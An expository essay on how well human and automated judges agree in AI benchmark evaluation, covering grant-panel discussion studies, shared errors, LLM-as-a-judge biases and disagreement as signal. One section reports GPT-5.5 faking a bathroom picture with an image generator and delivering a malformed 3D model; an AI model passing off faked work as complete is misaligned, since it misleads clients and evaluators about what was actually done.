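Discussion made the members of each panel agree much more, but it didn't make the panels agree with each other. Pier and colleagues emphasise that agreement between panels, measured by alpha, fell from 0.23 to −0.05. Most of that fall occurs because the second figure leaves out the weaker applications, which the panels never discussed. On the applications they did discuss, agreement between panels was close to zero before and after discussion.

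A second comparison gives some evidence that discussion made the panels' scores diverge. Across 12 applications, each discussed by at least two panels, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores widened from 0.7 to 1.3 points after discussion, counting only the assigned reviewers. With so few applications, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

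The scoring procedure also produced some of the agreement within panels. After the discussion, the three assigned reviewers announced their scores. The other members then scored privately, but anyone who went outside the announced range was supposed to tell the whole panel. For example, if all three reviewers announced a 3, a member who preferred a 5 was supposed to say so.

The applications may have been too similar in quality for the panels to agree on which were better. NIH had funded all 25, either at the first attempt or after revision. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) analysed individual ratings and didn't test discussion. They concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) report that the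 reliability in that study was zero (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14). They show that a value of zero is quite likely when researchers include only the best applications. With the full range of applications to two organisations, they found values above 0.6.

A panel that received a wider range of applications might therefore agree more with other panels, but many of those applications would be easy cases that need no discussion. On the close decisions, where panels spend their time, the experiment showed no sign that discussion led different panels to the same answer.

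Other studies of grant review suggest the same. In a Finnish experiment that Pier and colleagues cite, two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and discussion didn't improve reliability. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of applications across the funding line. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers' independent scores for European research fellowships already agreed closely with each other and with the score they settled on after meeting.

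A benchmark's judges can also become more alike if they train together and discuss difficult cases. One team might learn to accept a click at the end of a coin sound, while another team with the same written instructions learns to reject it. Both teams would report high agreement, but the same system could have a much higher pass rate with the first team.

### Tests with outside evidence

Researchers can test accuracy directly on tasks that have right answers. *Cicero* (2019) describes an experiment on relation extraction, in which people decide whether a text states a particular relation, for example between a person and a place. Live discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. Earlier systems, which showed workers general arguments for an answer, had raised it by 6.8 points.

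An earlier version of the paper, *Cicero* (2018), attributes the advantage to back-and-forth conversation, because some misunderstandings appear only after several turns. The workers were also trained to argue well, which may account for some of the gain. The 2019 version points out that majority voting often fails on the hardest questions, when most people are confused. In a discussion, one person who understands the question can persuade the others.

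This is the best evidence here that discussion can improve accuracy, but it comes from a task whose answer is in the text, so a person who finds it can prove it by pointing to the words. Nobody can prove in that way whether players will tire of a coin sound.

A developer could still test part of the task by adding faint clicks to some good sounds and counting how many damaged sounds the judges catch before and after discussion.

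Later outcomes can also provide outside evidence. Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores at the 2014 conference with the papers' citation counts seven years later. For 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. But for rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They concluded that the reviewing was good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

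They acknowledge that citations are a flawed measure of impact. Accepted papers also tend to have similar scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. To learn whether discussion helped, researchers would have to check whether scores given after it predict citations better than scores given before it.

### Which disputes can discussion settle?

Discussion should help most when one person has noticed something that another has missed. After NeurIPS released its 2021 decisions, the organisers showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews of papers the two committees had disagreed on. The leaders commented on 99 of these 203 papers and described some cases in which only one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof. If the two committees had talked, they could have checked the proof together.

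Many other disputes had no such solution. In 48% of the answers, the leader said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the leader stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7%, the leader thought the other committee was right. The people who replied may have been unusually diligent, so their committees' decisions may have been better than average, but reading the other side's arguments still seldom changed their minds.

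Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied which disputes people can resolve. They asked online workers whether a text states a relation, which has a right answer, and whether a text is sarcastic, which can be a matter of interpretation. The workers answered alone, then discussed disputed cases in groups of three, each with exactly one dissenter. Whether a group resolved a case depended partly on how much its members had disagreed at first and why, and partly on how much and how well they discussed it.

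The workers could choose from six reasons for a disagreement. Each could also arise with a coin sound, and each calls for a different response. The examples and remedies in this table are illustrations, not findings from the study:

| Reason for disagreement | Example with a coin sound | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone missed a detail | Ben didn't hear the click | listening again |
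| Missing context | the brief doesn't say whether the game is for phones | asking the developer |
| Unclear definition | Ana and Ben mean different things by "bright" | agreeing on example recordings |
| Conflicting evidence | the sound is charming but ends in a click | a rule about which matters more |
| Missing expertise | neither judge knows how 1980s consoles sounded | asking a specialist |
| Personal taste | Ana finds the sound tiresome and Ben doesn't | possibly nothing |

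Ana and Ben can settle the first case in seconds by talking. In the second, they could agree on a guess, but they still wouldn't know what the developer wanted. In the last, a consensus would hide a lasting disagreement, and players may be divided in the same way.

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) proposes a system that sends examples to a group for discussion only when disagreement is the main source of uncertainty. The group writes a guideline for similar cases in future, rather than only deciding the current one. If a sound ends with a click, for example, the group might write a rule to pass any sound that the developer could fix by trimming it. Other judges can then apply the rule, and the developer can object to it.

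### Persuasion and social pressure

It can be hard to tell whether someone has learned something from a discussion or has only deferred to others. In one of the grant panel meetings that Pier and colleagues filmed, a reviewer had given an application a 5. After a colleague who had given it a 1 described its strengths, he changed his score to 3 and said he had been too harsh. He may have recognised strengths he had missed, or he may have trusted the colleague because she was the application's main reviewer.

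A case from another panel looks more like deference to rank. Three reviewers had each announced a final score of 4 for an application. The chair remarked that 4 was a very high score given the serious concerns they had raised, and all three changed to 5, a worse score, though the chair had pointed out no new fault. The assigned reviewers' average in this panel had started at 3.0. In a different panel, the average for the same application also started at 3.0, and it was still 3.0 after the meeting.

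Members of the four panels challenged each other's scores 15 times, and reviewers changed their scores more often in meetings with more challenges. But four meetings are too few to show that the challenges caused the changes. The people who speak first may also influence the rest of the panel. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019) say in *Laughter and the Chair* that each member anchors their score to the scores the assigned reviewers announce.

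People also tend to move towards the majority when they have to explain their decisions to others, according to research that Pier and colleagues cite. Asking Ana to defend a lone fail in front of five colleagues is therefore risky, especially if she can't easily explain why a sound is tiresome. A fail for a click is easier to defend because she can play the click again, so open discussion may favour faults that are easy to demonstrate over faults that matter more to players.

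Pressure to finish can have a similar effect. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research showing that under time limits, people exchange fewer arguments and the discussion becomes more polarised. They also cite a study in which jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their minds more often and were more confident in the result. A group's confidence after a long debate is therefore weak evidence that it reached the right answer.

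### Safeguards

Several precautions can make it easier for people to keep a view they still hold. Schaekermann and colleagues combined many of them in their study:

- Workers gave their first answer, their confidence and their evidence before any discussion.
- They discussed cases in writing under random pseudonyms, so they couldn't defer to a colleague's rank or tone of voice.
- They voted privately at the end and saw the others' votes only afterwards.
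- They could vote "irresolvable" instead of joining a consensus.
- Workers with fewer disputes to discuss got other tasks to fill the time, so nobody could avoid work by guessing what the others would say.

Because the researchers used these precautions together, their study can't show how much each one contributed. Earlier research supports some of them, including written discussion, which can avoid bias from a speaker's tone of voice. Pseudonyms have a drawback for open-ended work, because judges may want to know when a comment comes from someone with relevant expertise. A judge could mention such expertise without giving their name, for example by saying they have designed sounds for old consoles.

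Teams that prefer to meet in person can still record everyone's verdict first and hold a private vote at the end. They can also have the most senior person speak last, a precaution suggested by the chair's remark about the score of 4.

The choice of group matters too. Schaekermann and colleagues cite a proposal to encourage dissent, include different kinds of people, and have independent groups discuss the same problem. A more varied group may report slightly lower agreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders, found less disagreement between reviewers of the same gender, although most of the effects it measured were small. A team that selects its judges for high agreement could end up with people who have the same blind spots.

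Pier and colleagues suggest two ways to keep panels' scoring standards from diverging, though they tested neither. Reviewers could switch between panels, so that no panel develops its own meaning for a score of 4. Or every panel could review the same few standard applications, which would show whether one had become stricter than another. A benchmark could use the second method by giving all its teams of judges the same small set of outputs, mostly borderline ones, and comparing the teams' verdicts after discussion.

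## Can judges agree and still be wrong?

Judges who train together and settle on a shared standard may give the same verdict on nearly every output. It is natural to conclude that their verdicts are right, but this conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The judges agree.
2. Their errors are independent, so they rarely make the same mistake.
3. They apply the standard that the benchmark intends.

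If all three are true, agreement is strong evidence that the verdict is right. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge about 80% of good coin sounds and 80% of bad ones correctly, and their errors are independent. They are both right on about 64% of the sounds and both wrong on about 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time.

Agreement among judges is the easiest premise to check, although average agreement may be high mostly because of outputs that any judge would fail. Measuring agreement can't test the other two premises, because it only compares the judges with each other.

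### The faked bathroom picture

Judges could all make the same mistake, such as approving the bathroom picture that GPT-5.5 faked with an image generator. According to the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 report, the client supplied a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan with dimensions, options for arranging the furniture, and photorealistic pictures of the redesigned bathroom. Designers normally make such pictures from a 3D model of the room. A client who approved GPT-5.5's picture would have no usable model of the bathroom and no assurance that its fittings would fit the real room.

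Judges who look only at the picture, without opening the malformed 3D model delivered with it, will wrongly agree that the render is good. The Center's report doesn't suggest that its human judges made this mistake, but it is easy to make with 20 minutes per project.

Judges can agree on a wrong verdict without influencing each other. Suppose three judges work separately, and each has a 25% chance of opening the model. All three will miss the fake 42% of the time, and at least two will miss it 84% of the time. With five judges, the majority will miss it 90% of the time. A larger panel helps only if most of its members would judge that output correctly on their own.

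Automated judges can share errors too. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared the scores of two small language models with human ratings. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, but only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human ratings. Both models scored too high, by an average of 23 and 10 points. Inconsistency among the human raters could explain some of the low correlation, but not why both models scored too high.

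Judges may also rely on the same faulty material. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. They also gave automated judges references that people had deliberately made wrong. The judges' agreement with experts, measured by kappa, was 0.21 with these references and 0.69 with correct human-written ones. Judges who trusted the same wrong reference could still agree closely with each other.

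Sometimes the output being judged comes from an unrealistic test. Some benchmarks for customer-service agents use a model to play the customer. Caban cites a study in which the agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model was used. Judges might agree perfectly about how well the agent handled a conversation that no real customer would have had.

### Agreement on different standards

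Judges can also examine the work carefully and agree on a standard that nobody else uses. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) tested this with six pairs of researchers, each acting as a separate research group. Each pair wrote instructions for rating chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on how appropriate, informative and humanlike they were. All the pairs started from the same one-sentence definitions of these properties.

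The two members of each pair rated 50 replies separately, then met for up to 30 minutes to discuss their differences. Their target was an average kappa of 0.7. Two pairs rated the same replies again after each meeting until they reached the target, then repeated the process with a new batch. The other four pairs moved on to new replies after every meeting, and none reached 0.7.

Agreement was higher within each of the two successful pairs than between them. One reason appears in their instructions for rating information content, where one pair considered how specific a reply was and the other considered its length and whether its facts were correct. The remaining four pairs split over what "humanlike" meant. Two ignored the conversation before the reply, so a reply that merely repeated the other speaker's words could score highly, while the other two gave such a reply a low score. Lee and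 colleagues compare this to common law, in which decisions on particular cases become rules that differ from country to country.

The researchers then gave each pair's instructions to online workers, who rated 400 replies. The table shows kappa between workers:

| Workers compared | Appropriate | Information | Humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both using pair 1's instructions | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
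| Both using pair 2's instructions | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One using pair 1's, one using pair 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same instructions, average for pairs 3–6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different instructions, average for pairs 3–6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Giving workers different instructions lowered agreement most clearly on humanlikeness and had little effect on appropriateness for pairs 3–6. But agreement was low even between many workers who had the same instructions. These workers had qualified by reaching an average kappa above 0.7 with the researchers in a trial, but that level of agreement didn't carry over to the larger job.

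Lee and colleagues warn against treating reliability as a proxy for validity or for reproducibility (whether another group would get the same results). Their study supports the warning about reproducibility more directly, because chatbot replies have no answer key to show which pair was wrong, and the short definitions may not have had a single intended meaning. Still, a pair that had misunderstood the intended standard could not have discovered this from its own kappa. It is less clear that trying to raise agreement caused the differences between pairs. The main comparison between them begins after they had held discussions, so they may have started with different ideas.

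In SummEval, a study of machine-written summaries, online workers agreed reasonably well with each other and experts agreed closely with each other, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated. Each group was internally consistent, but they can't both have been measuring the same quality well.

### What low reliability limits

Reliability still matters, because if an output has a right verdict and Ana and Ben disagree about it, one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half the rate at which they disagree. Two judges who agree on 80% of outputs are wrong about at least 10% of them on average.

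The agreement rate sets a minimum error rate but no useful maximum. If the Remote Labor Index's 94.4% is average pairwise agreement, its judges were wrong about at least 2.8% of outputs on average, more than the 1.6% that passed. They could also have been wrong about every output they agreed on, which would make their average error rate 97.2%. That is implausible, but we know this from looking at the work, because the agreement figure is consistent with it.

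Under the standard theory of measurement error, the correlation between one judge's ratings and the quality they are meant to measure can't exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. If reliability is 0.36, the correlation can be at most 0.6, however well the judge understands the standard.

This limit applies to a single judge. If three such judges make independent errors, their average has a reliability of 0.63, and the maximum correlation rises to 0.79. Unreliable verdicts can therefore still rank AI systems fairly accurately over many outputs, although random errors inflate very low pass rates. But if none of the judges open the 3D models, another hundred verdicts will make the pass rate more precise without correcting the error they share.

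### Is human agreement a ceiling for automated judges?

Researchers often treat the rate at which people agree with each other as the highest score an automated judge could reach. If two experts agree 71% of the time, a model that agrees with them 71% of the time seems to have done as well as possible.

An automated judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it never assesses the output. Suppose people pass a certain coin sound 80% of the time. Two people judging independently will agree about it 68% of the time, because both pass it in 64% of cases and both fail it in 4%. An automated judge that always passes it will agree with a person 80% of the time.

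*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed the same effect by simulation. Two simulated people labelled cases with some randomness, and a statistical model learned from their labels. Kappa averaged 0.16 between the two people and 0.35 between the model and each person. The model agreed more because it always chose the more likely label, while the people sometimes didn't. The paper also cites 20 real systems that exceeded human agreement. In the simulations, the model could fall below human agreement if it lacked information that the people used, as an automated judge does when it can't open a 3D model.

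GDPval's automated judge, based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automated judge may be able to score higher than 71%, depending on how the experts' disagreements are distributed. Ignoring ties, suppose the experts were divided in the same proportion on every output. About 82% of them would have to make the more popular choice to produce 71% agreement, so a judge that always made that choice would agree with a given expert 82% of the time. If the experts were instead unanimous on some outputs and evenly split on the rest, the highest possible score would be 71%. GDPval's judge was therefore between 5 and 16 percentage points below the best possible score.

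The automated judge's agreement with experts was lower on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, a difference the average hides. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own responses. A preference built into the automated judge affects every comparison in the same direction, whereas individual experts' odd preferences may cancel out. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the judge had no internet access, could run only Python, and struggled with sounds other than speech. They don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

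Some comparisons with human agreement also give the automated judge an advantage. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images. Weighted kappa averaged 0.53 between two people and was 0.73 between the automated judge and the majority of all four, higher than for any pair of people. But a majority is steadier than one person, so it is easier to match. Comparing correlations with average scores is fairer. Each person's scores had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three, while the automated judge's had a correlation of 0.70 with the average of all four. The judge still did slightly better than the people, but the difference was much smaller than the difference between the two kappas.

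Other researchers use human agreement to define the right answer. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers scored proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals on which agreement was high, 92 in all. Human researchers are estimated to agree with its answers 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60%, and guessing would score 50%. Baig and colleagues argue that there is no alternative to human judgement for tasks this hard to verify. But if a model noticed a flaw that all the researchers had missed, its answer would be counted as wrong.

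The same limitation applies to formal tests of whether a model can replace human judges, such as the one proposed in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). A model can pass by closely matching human judgments, including the mistakes people share.

### The right ranking at the wrong level

The Center for AI Safety also tried to automate the Remote Labor Index's pass/fail verdicts. Its automated judge is an AI agent that opens the AI system's work and the professional's in real applications, inspects them, and decides whether a client would accept the AI system's work. The researchers first ran it on four earlier systems and adjusted a single threshold to match the 3.3% of their work that people had passed. They then used it on two newer systems:

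| System | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge passed nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did, and more than twice as much of Opus 4.8's. Yet its ranking of the systems correlated with the human ranking at 0.90, where 1 means the same order. Swapping two adjacent items in a ranking of five gives exactly 0.90.

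Both results are possible because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. A scale that tripled every weight would still rank suitcases correctly. A judge that passes some bad work will also rank systems correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them and it passes good work more often than bad.

This judge wrongly passed a larger share of rejected work from some systems than from others. It passed only about 3% of the earlier systems' work, so it can't have passed much more than 3% of the work that people rejected. Even if it passed everything that people accepted from the newer systems, it must have passed at least about 12% of what they rejected from GPT-5.5 and 11% from Opus 4.8. The ranking still held because the judge was most lenient with systems that really were better. If it had been this lenient with a weak system whose files merely looked good, that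 system could have risen in the ranking.

Correcting the pass rate with the judge's error rates on earlier systems would not have solved the problem. If the judge had passed 80% of those systems' acceptable work, the correction would have raised GPT-5.5's pass rate from 17.9% to about 22%, even further from the human figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the correction still works when the share of good outputs changes, but only if the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs stay the same.

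*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example of a judge whose error rates differed between the models it judged. Mistral Large judged two other models' answers to biology questions. It passed a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, by 38 percentage points for one model but only 9 for the other. Correcting both models' results with one set of error rates could lead to a confident but false conclusion that the better model was worse.

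The Center attributes its judge's failure to AI agents' weakness at operating professional software. The second agent, which had the new systems revise their work, may also have contributed. Those revisions would tend to remove the faults an AI agent can detect and leave the ones it can't, which an automated judge would probably miss too.

The Center considers the automated judge useful for tracking relative progress, but even this use calls for caution, because the judge and people differed on how much the systems had improved. The automated judge passed about six times as much of the newer systems' work as of the earlier systems' work, while people passed about two to two and a half times as much.

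An automated judge can also agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still be too strict. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark of AI assistants that serve groups of people, the automated judge matched the human majority on 89.3% of individual criteria, while people matched each other on 89.8%. The automated judge ranked the three systems in the same order as every human judge did, but its average score was 0.13 lower than the majority's.

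### People who see a model's verdict first

Comparisons with human judges assume that people reach their verdicts without help from a model. The procedure used in *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of difficult software tasks, weakens this assumption. Engineers judged whether AI agents' work met individual criteria. On five tasks, a second engineer judged the same work without seeing the first engineer's labels. But wherever all three automated judges agreed, both engineers saw the automated verdict before confirming or overturning it.

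| Compared with the first engineer | Same verdict on a criterion | Same preferred attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Second engineer | 85% | 14 of 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85% | 14 of 15 |
| Fable 5.1 | 86% | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 9 of 15 |

Heiner and colleagues conclude that the automated judges agreed with engineers about as often as engineers agreed with each other. But seeing the same automated verdict could have raised both kinds of agreement. Suppose two engineers working without help would each independently agree with a unanimous automated verdict 85% of the time. They would then agree with each other 74.5% of the time. If seeing the verdict first makes each engineer drop half their objections, they will agree with the automated judges 92.5% of the time and with each other 86% of the time, even if they are no better at judging software.

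The actual effect could be smaller, because an automated verdict can help an engineer notice a real fault and the engineers were free to overturn it. Heiner and colleagues don't report how often the automated judges were unanimous or how often the engineers overruled them, so the 85% could be close to what independent engineers would have reached or well above it. Similarly, the raters in Yu and colleagues' image study could see an automated judge's findings while they worked.

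Judges can agree closely on individual criteria and still disagree about which attempt is better. GPT-6 Astra matched the first engineer on 86% of the criteria but preferred the same attempt in only nine of 15 pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement on preferences could be anywhere from 32% to 84%. The benchmark's actual automated judge, GPT-6 Sol, was not one of the three in this comparison.

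Researchers could measure the influence of automated verdicts by hiding them from both engineers on a random half of the criteria. If the engineers agreed with the automated judges and with each other as often on that half as on the other, seeing the verdicts probably made little difference. If they agreed less often, the rate on the hidden half would be the better human baseline.

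## When is disagreement information, and how many judges does it take to measure it?

When researchers score an automated judge against the human majority, they assume the outvoted people were wrong. That may be true of someone who missed a click in a game's coin sound. But suppose that after hearing the sound five hundred times, seven of ten human judges could still bear it and three couldn't. If players divide the same way, nobody has made a mistake, and a plain "pass" doesn't show that three players in ten may turn the sound off.

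### Two views of a split verdict

On one view, every output has a true verdict, and a judge who gives a different one has made an error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic example, Dawid and Skene's 1979 method for estimating the true labels and each judge's reliability together. Majority voting makes sense on this view because errors that judges don't share tend to cancel out.

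On the other view, some outputs are acceptable to some competent people and not to others, so the spread of verdicts is itself the finding. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 against seven "myths" of human annotation, including the idea that each item has a single truth. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) summarises Aroyo and Welty's argument as being that disagreement can come from ambiguous content, vague guidelines or differences between people. Barbara Plank called such disagreement "human label variation" in 2022. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) explains that this variation affects how researchers collect data and how they train and evaluate models.

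The choice between these views can change which AI system looks better. In an invented example, two systems each make 100 coin sounds, and a large panel judges them. Each of system A's sounds gets a pass from 60% of the judges. All the judges pass 70 of system B's sounds and fail the other 30.

| | Sounds that a majority passes | Average share of judges who pass a sound |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 60% |
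| System B | 70% | 70% |

If the dissenting judges are mistaken, all of A's sounds are acceptable and A is better. If judges differ in the same way as clients, a client would accept 60% of A's sounds and 70% of B's, so B is better.

The same question arises for the Remote Labor Index, where a single judge may have passed two to three times as many outputs as the majority did. The higher rate could be a fair estimate of how often a client would accept the work, or many of the single judge's passes could be false.

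Both views can be right about different parts of one task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place tasks on a scale of subjectivity, and the requirements in the coin brief span the whole scale. Anyone can measure whether the sound lasts less than half a second, so disagreement about that is an error. Guidelines can describe the sound of a 1980s console fairly well but will leave some doubtful cases. Whether the sound is bearable depends on the listener's experience and taste, and for that question Kraus and Kroll would keep the full spread of answers.

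They also warn against writing ever more detailed rules to force agreement. They retell a case in which researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by how violent they were and focused on getting their coders to agree. The coders agreed, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

### Telling errors from differences of standard

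Collecting more verdicts on the same output doesn't show which view is right. *What Majority Labels Hide* cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and disagreement persisted as more ratings were collected. This suggests that more ratings won't always produce a clear majority. But an even split doesn't necessarily mean that judges have different standards, because any number of judges with the same standard would also split evenly over a sound exactly on the pass mark.

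Asking the same judges again is more informative. Suppose 50 of 100 judges pass a sound. If random errors caused the split, about half would repeat their verdict some weeks later, whereas nearly all would if they had different standards. The pathologists in the breast-biopsy study changed their own diagnosis of atypia nearly half the time, so much of their disagreement came from inconsistency rather than settled differences of opinion.

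Chew and colleagues express this as a sum:

label = true label + difficulty of the item + the judge's lasting tendency + a momentary slip

Repeated judgements can separate momentary slips from lasting differences, but they can't show whether a lasting difference is legitimate. In one of Chew and colleagues' illustrations, two people check the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. One has medical expertise and answers "true" both times, while the other answers "false" both times. Their disagreement is stable and depends on who is judging, but the second person is wrong because the claim is true.

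Evidence would probably change that person's mind. Judges therefore need to see the relevant evidence as well as judge again:

| Cause of the disagreement | If the judge simply tries again | If the judge sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary slip | the verdict often changes | the verdict usually changes |
| Missing knowledge or poor equipment | the verdict stays the same | the verdict usually changes |
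| Different standard | the verdict stays the same | the verdict stays the same |

If Ben passes a sound with a click, Ana can play him the click on good headphones. If he hears it and still passes the sound because the developer could trim the click off, they know that they have different standards.

Chew and colleagues also describe a version of their model in which the true label differs between judges, and a way to assess which version better suits a task. A judge's unusual standard should also show up as a pattern across many outputs, even if no judge sees the same output twice.

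### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses that four AI models had written to invented users with mental health problems. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response states the limits of an AI. After training together for 90 minutes, they worked independently, without knowing which model had written each response.

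Single-rater reliability, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening. All eight values were below 0.40, the usual threshold for "poor" reliability.

If the disagreement were error, the remedy would be to average more ratings. By the standard formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about ten psychiatrists to rate active listening and 42 to rate boundaries. The average of 42 ratings would be stable, but it might represent a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds.

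In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained how they had rated the responses. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and gave the highest ratings overall. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, and gave the lowest ratings. On boundaries, C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few responses did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave scores of 3, 4 and 5.

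Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20. A negative alpha means two judges' ratings of the same output differ more, on average, than two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. This can happen because a random draw sometimes picks two ratings by the same judge. Suppose Ana gives every coin sound a 4 and Ben gives every sound a 2. Their ratings of the same sound always differ, but two ratings drawn from the pool match about half the time. Observed disagreement is then about twice the expected amount, so alpha is close to −1. For three judges who each stick to a different score, alpha is about −0.5.

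A negative alpha therefore doesn't necessarily mean that judges rank outputs in opposite orders. Jafari and colleagues point out that C gave a 2 for boundaries to 96% of the responses that A gave a 4. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all the responses, so C was only slightly more likely to give a 2 when A gave a 4. The single-rater reliability for boundaries was slightly above zero, which also suggests that the psychiatrists differed more in strictness than in how they ranked the responses.

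The interviews suggest that a rubric for boundaries would be better with separate criteria for whether the response includes a reminder that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about whether the reminder is essential, but readers could see from the results that this was the dispute.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about those on ADHD. Jafari and colleagues think the psychiatrists differ in how much risk they tolerate and how directive they want an AI to be. They doubt that adjudication would help, because an expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. They suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, and reporting the ratings for each approach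 separately.

Carelessness can't plausibly explain C's scores for boundaries. The evidence that disagreement followed clinical schools of thought is weaker, because each school had only one representative. C might differ from A because of training, temperament or a general distrust of AI in mental health care. No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so we don't know how consistent each one was. Jafari and colleagues also argue that C's high scores on two harm factors fit C's strictness, but they describe the direction of the scale inconsistently. If 5 was the best score, as they say at one point, C saw very little harm. They call the study an existence proof and say other panels should repeat it.

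### A larger study of physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the individual judge mattered much less in HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating medical AI. In about 61,000 yes/no decisions, 186 physicians judged whether AI responses met particular criteria, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, or about 4% of the variation among physicians judging the same case. Few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the others.

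The physicians may still have been strict about different kinds of case, which this figure wouldn't show. Each physician judged a given case only once, so the data can't separate such differences from momentary slips.

Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether the conversations themselves caused disagreement. Physicians had separately marked which conversations lacked context or contained ambiguous wording, and which involved real medical uncertainty. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while medical uncertainty alone had no effect. When information is missing, two careful physicians can disagree because they imagine different patients. Task writers can prevent some of this by supplying the missing details, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

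### A distribution instead of one verdict

If disagreement carries information, a score should preserve it. Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues (2025), in *ORCA*, did this for AI models that answer questions about recordings. People rated the answers from 1 to 5, and two of the answers show what an average conceals:

| Question | Model's answer | Ratings | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
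| What is the link between the speakers? | a coach and a student | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| How would you describe the sound texture? | complex and layered | 1, 3, 3, 5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The reference answer to the first question was "equestrian coach-rider", so the raters agreed that the model was partly right. The reference answer to the second was "muffled and chaotic", and raters disagreed about whether the model's answer, "complex and layered", was close enough.

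ORCA is a model that reads the question, the reference answer, an explanation and the answer to be judged, then predicts how human ratings would be distributed. It uses a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*:

average = a / (a + b)

variance = ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1))

With the ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, the first answer's average and variance correspond to an *a* of about 10 and a *b* of about 8.5, which gives a single narrow hump. For the second answer, both are 0.25, which gives a U shape with most ratings near the extremes, even though two of the four people chose the middle rating. Four ratings are too few to tell whether opinion is polarised or just widely spread.

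The best version of ORCA predicted average human ratings about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary automated judge (rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.90). ORCA also predicted the variance of human ratings better than disagreement among several automated judges did.

Sedláček and colleagues tried to remove errors before interpreting the remaining disagreement. The 37 raters could flag faulty questions, references or explanations, and six experts reviewed the flagged items. The researchers then discarded about a third of the ratings. Alpha was 0.59 for the discarded ratings, and removing them raised the overall alpha from 0.76 to 0.82.

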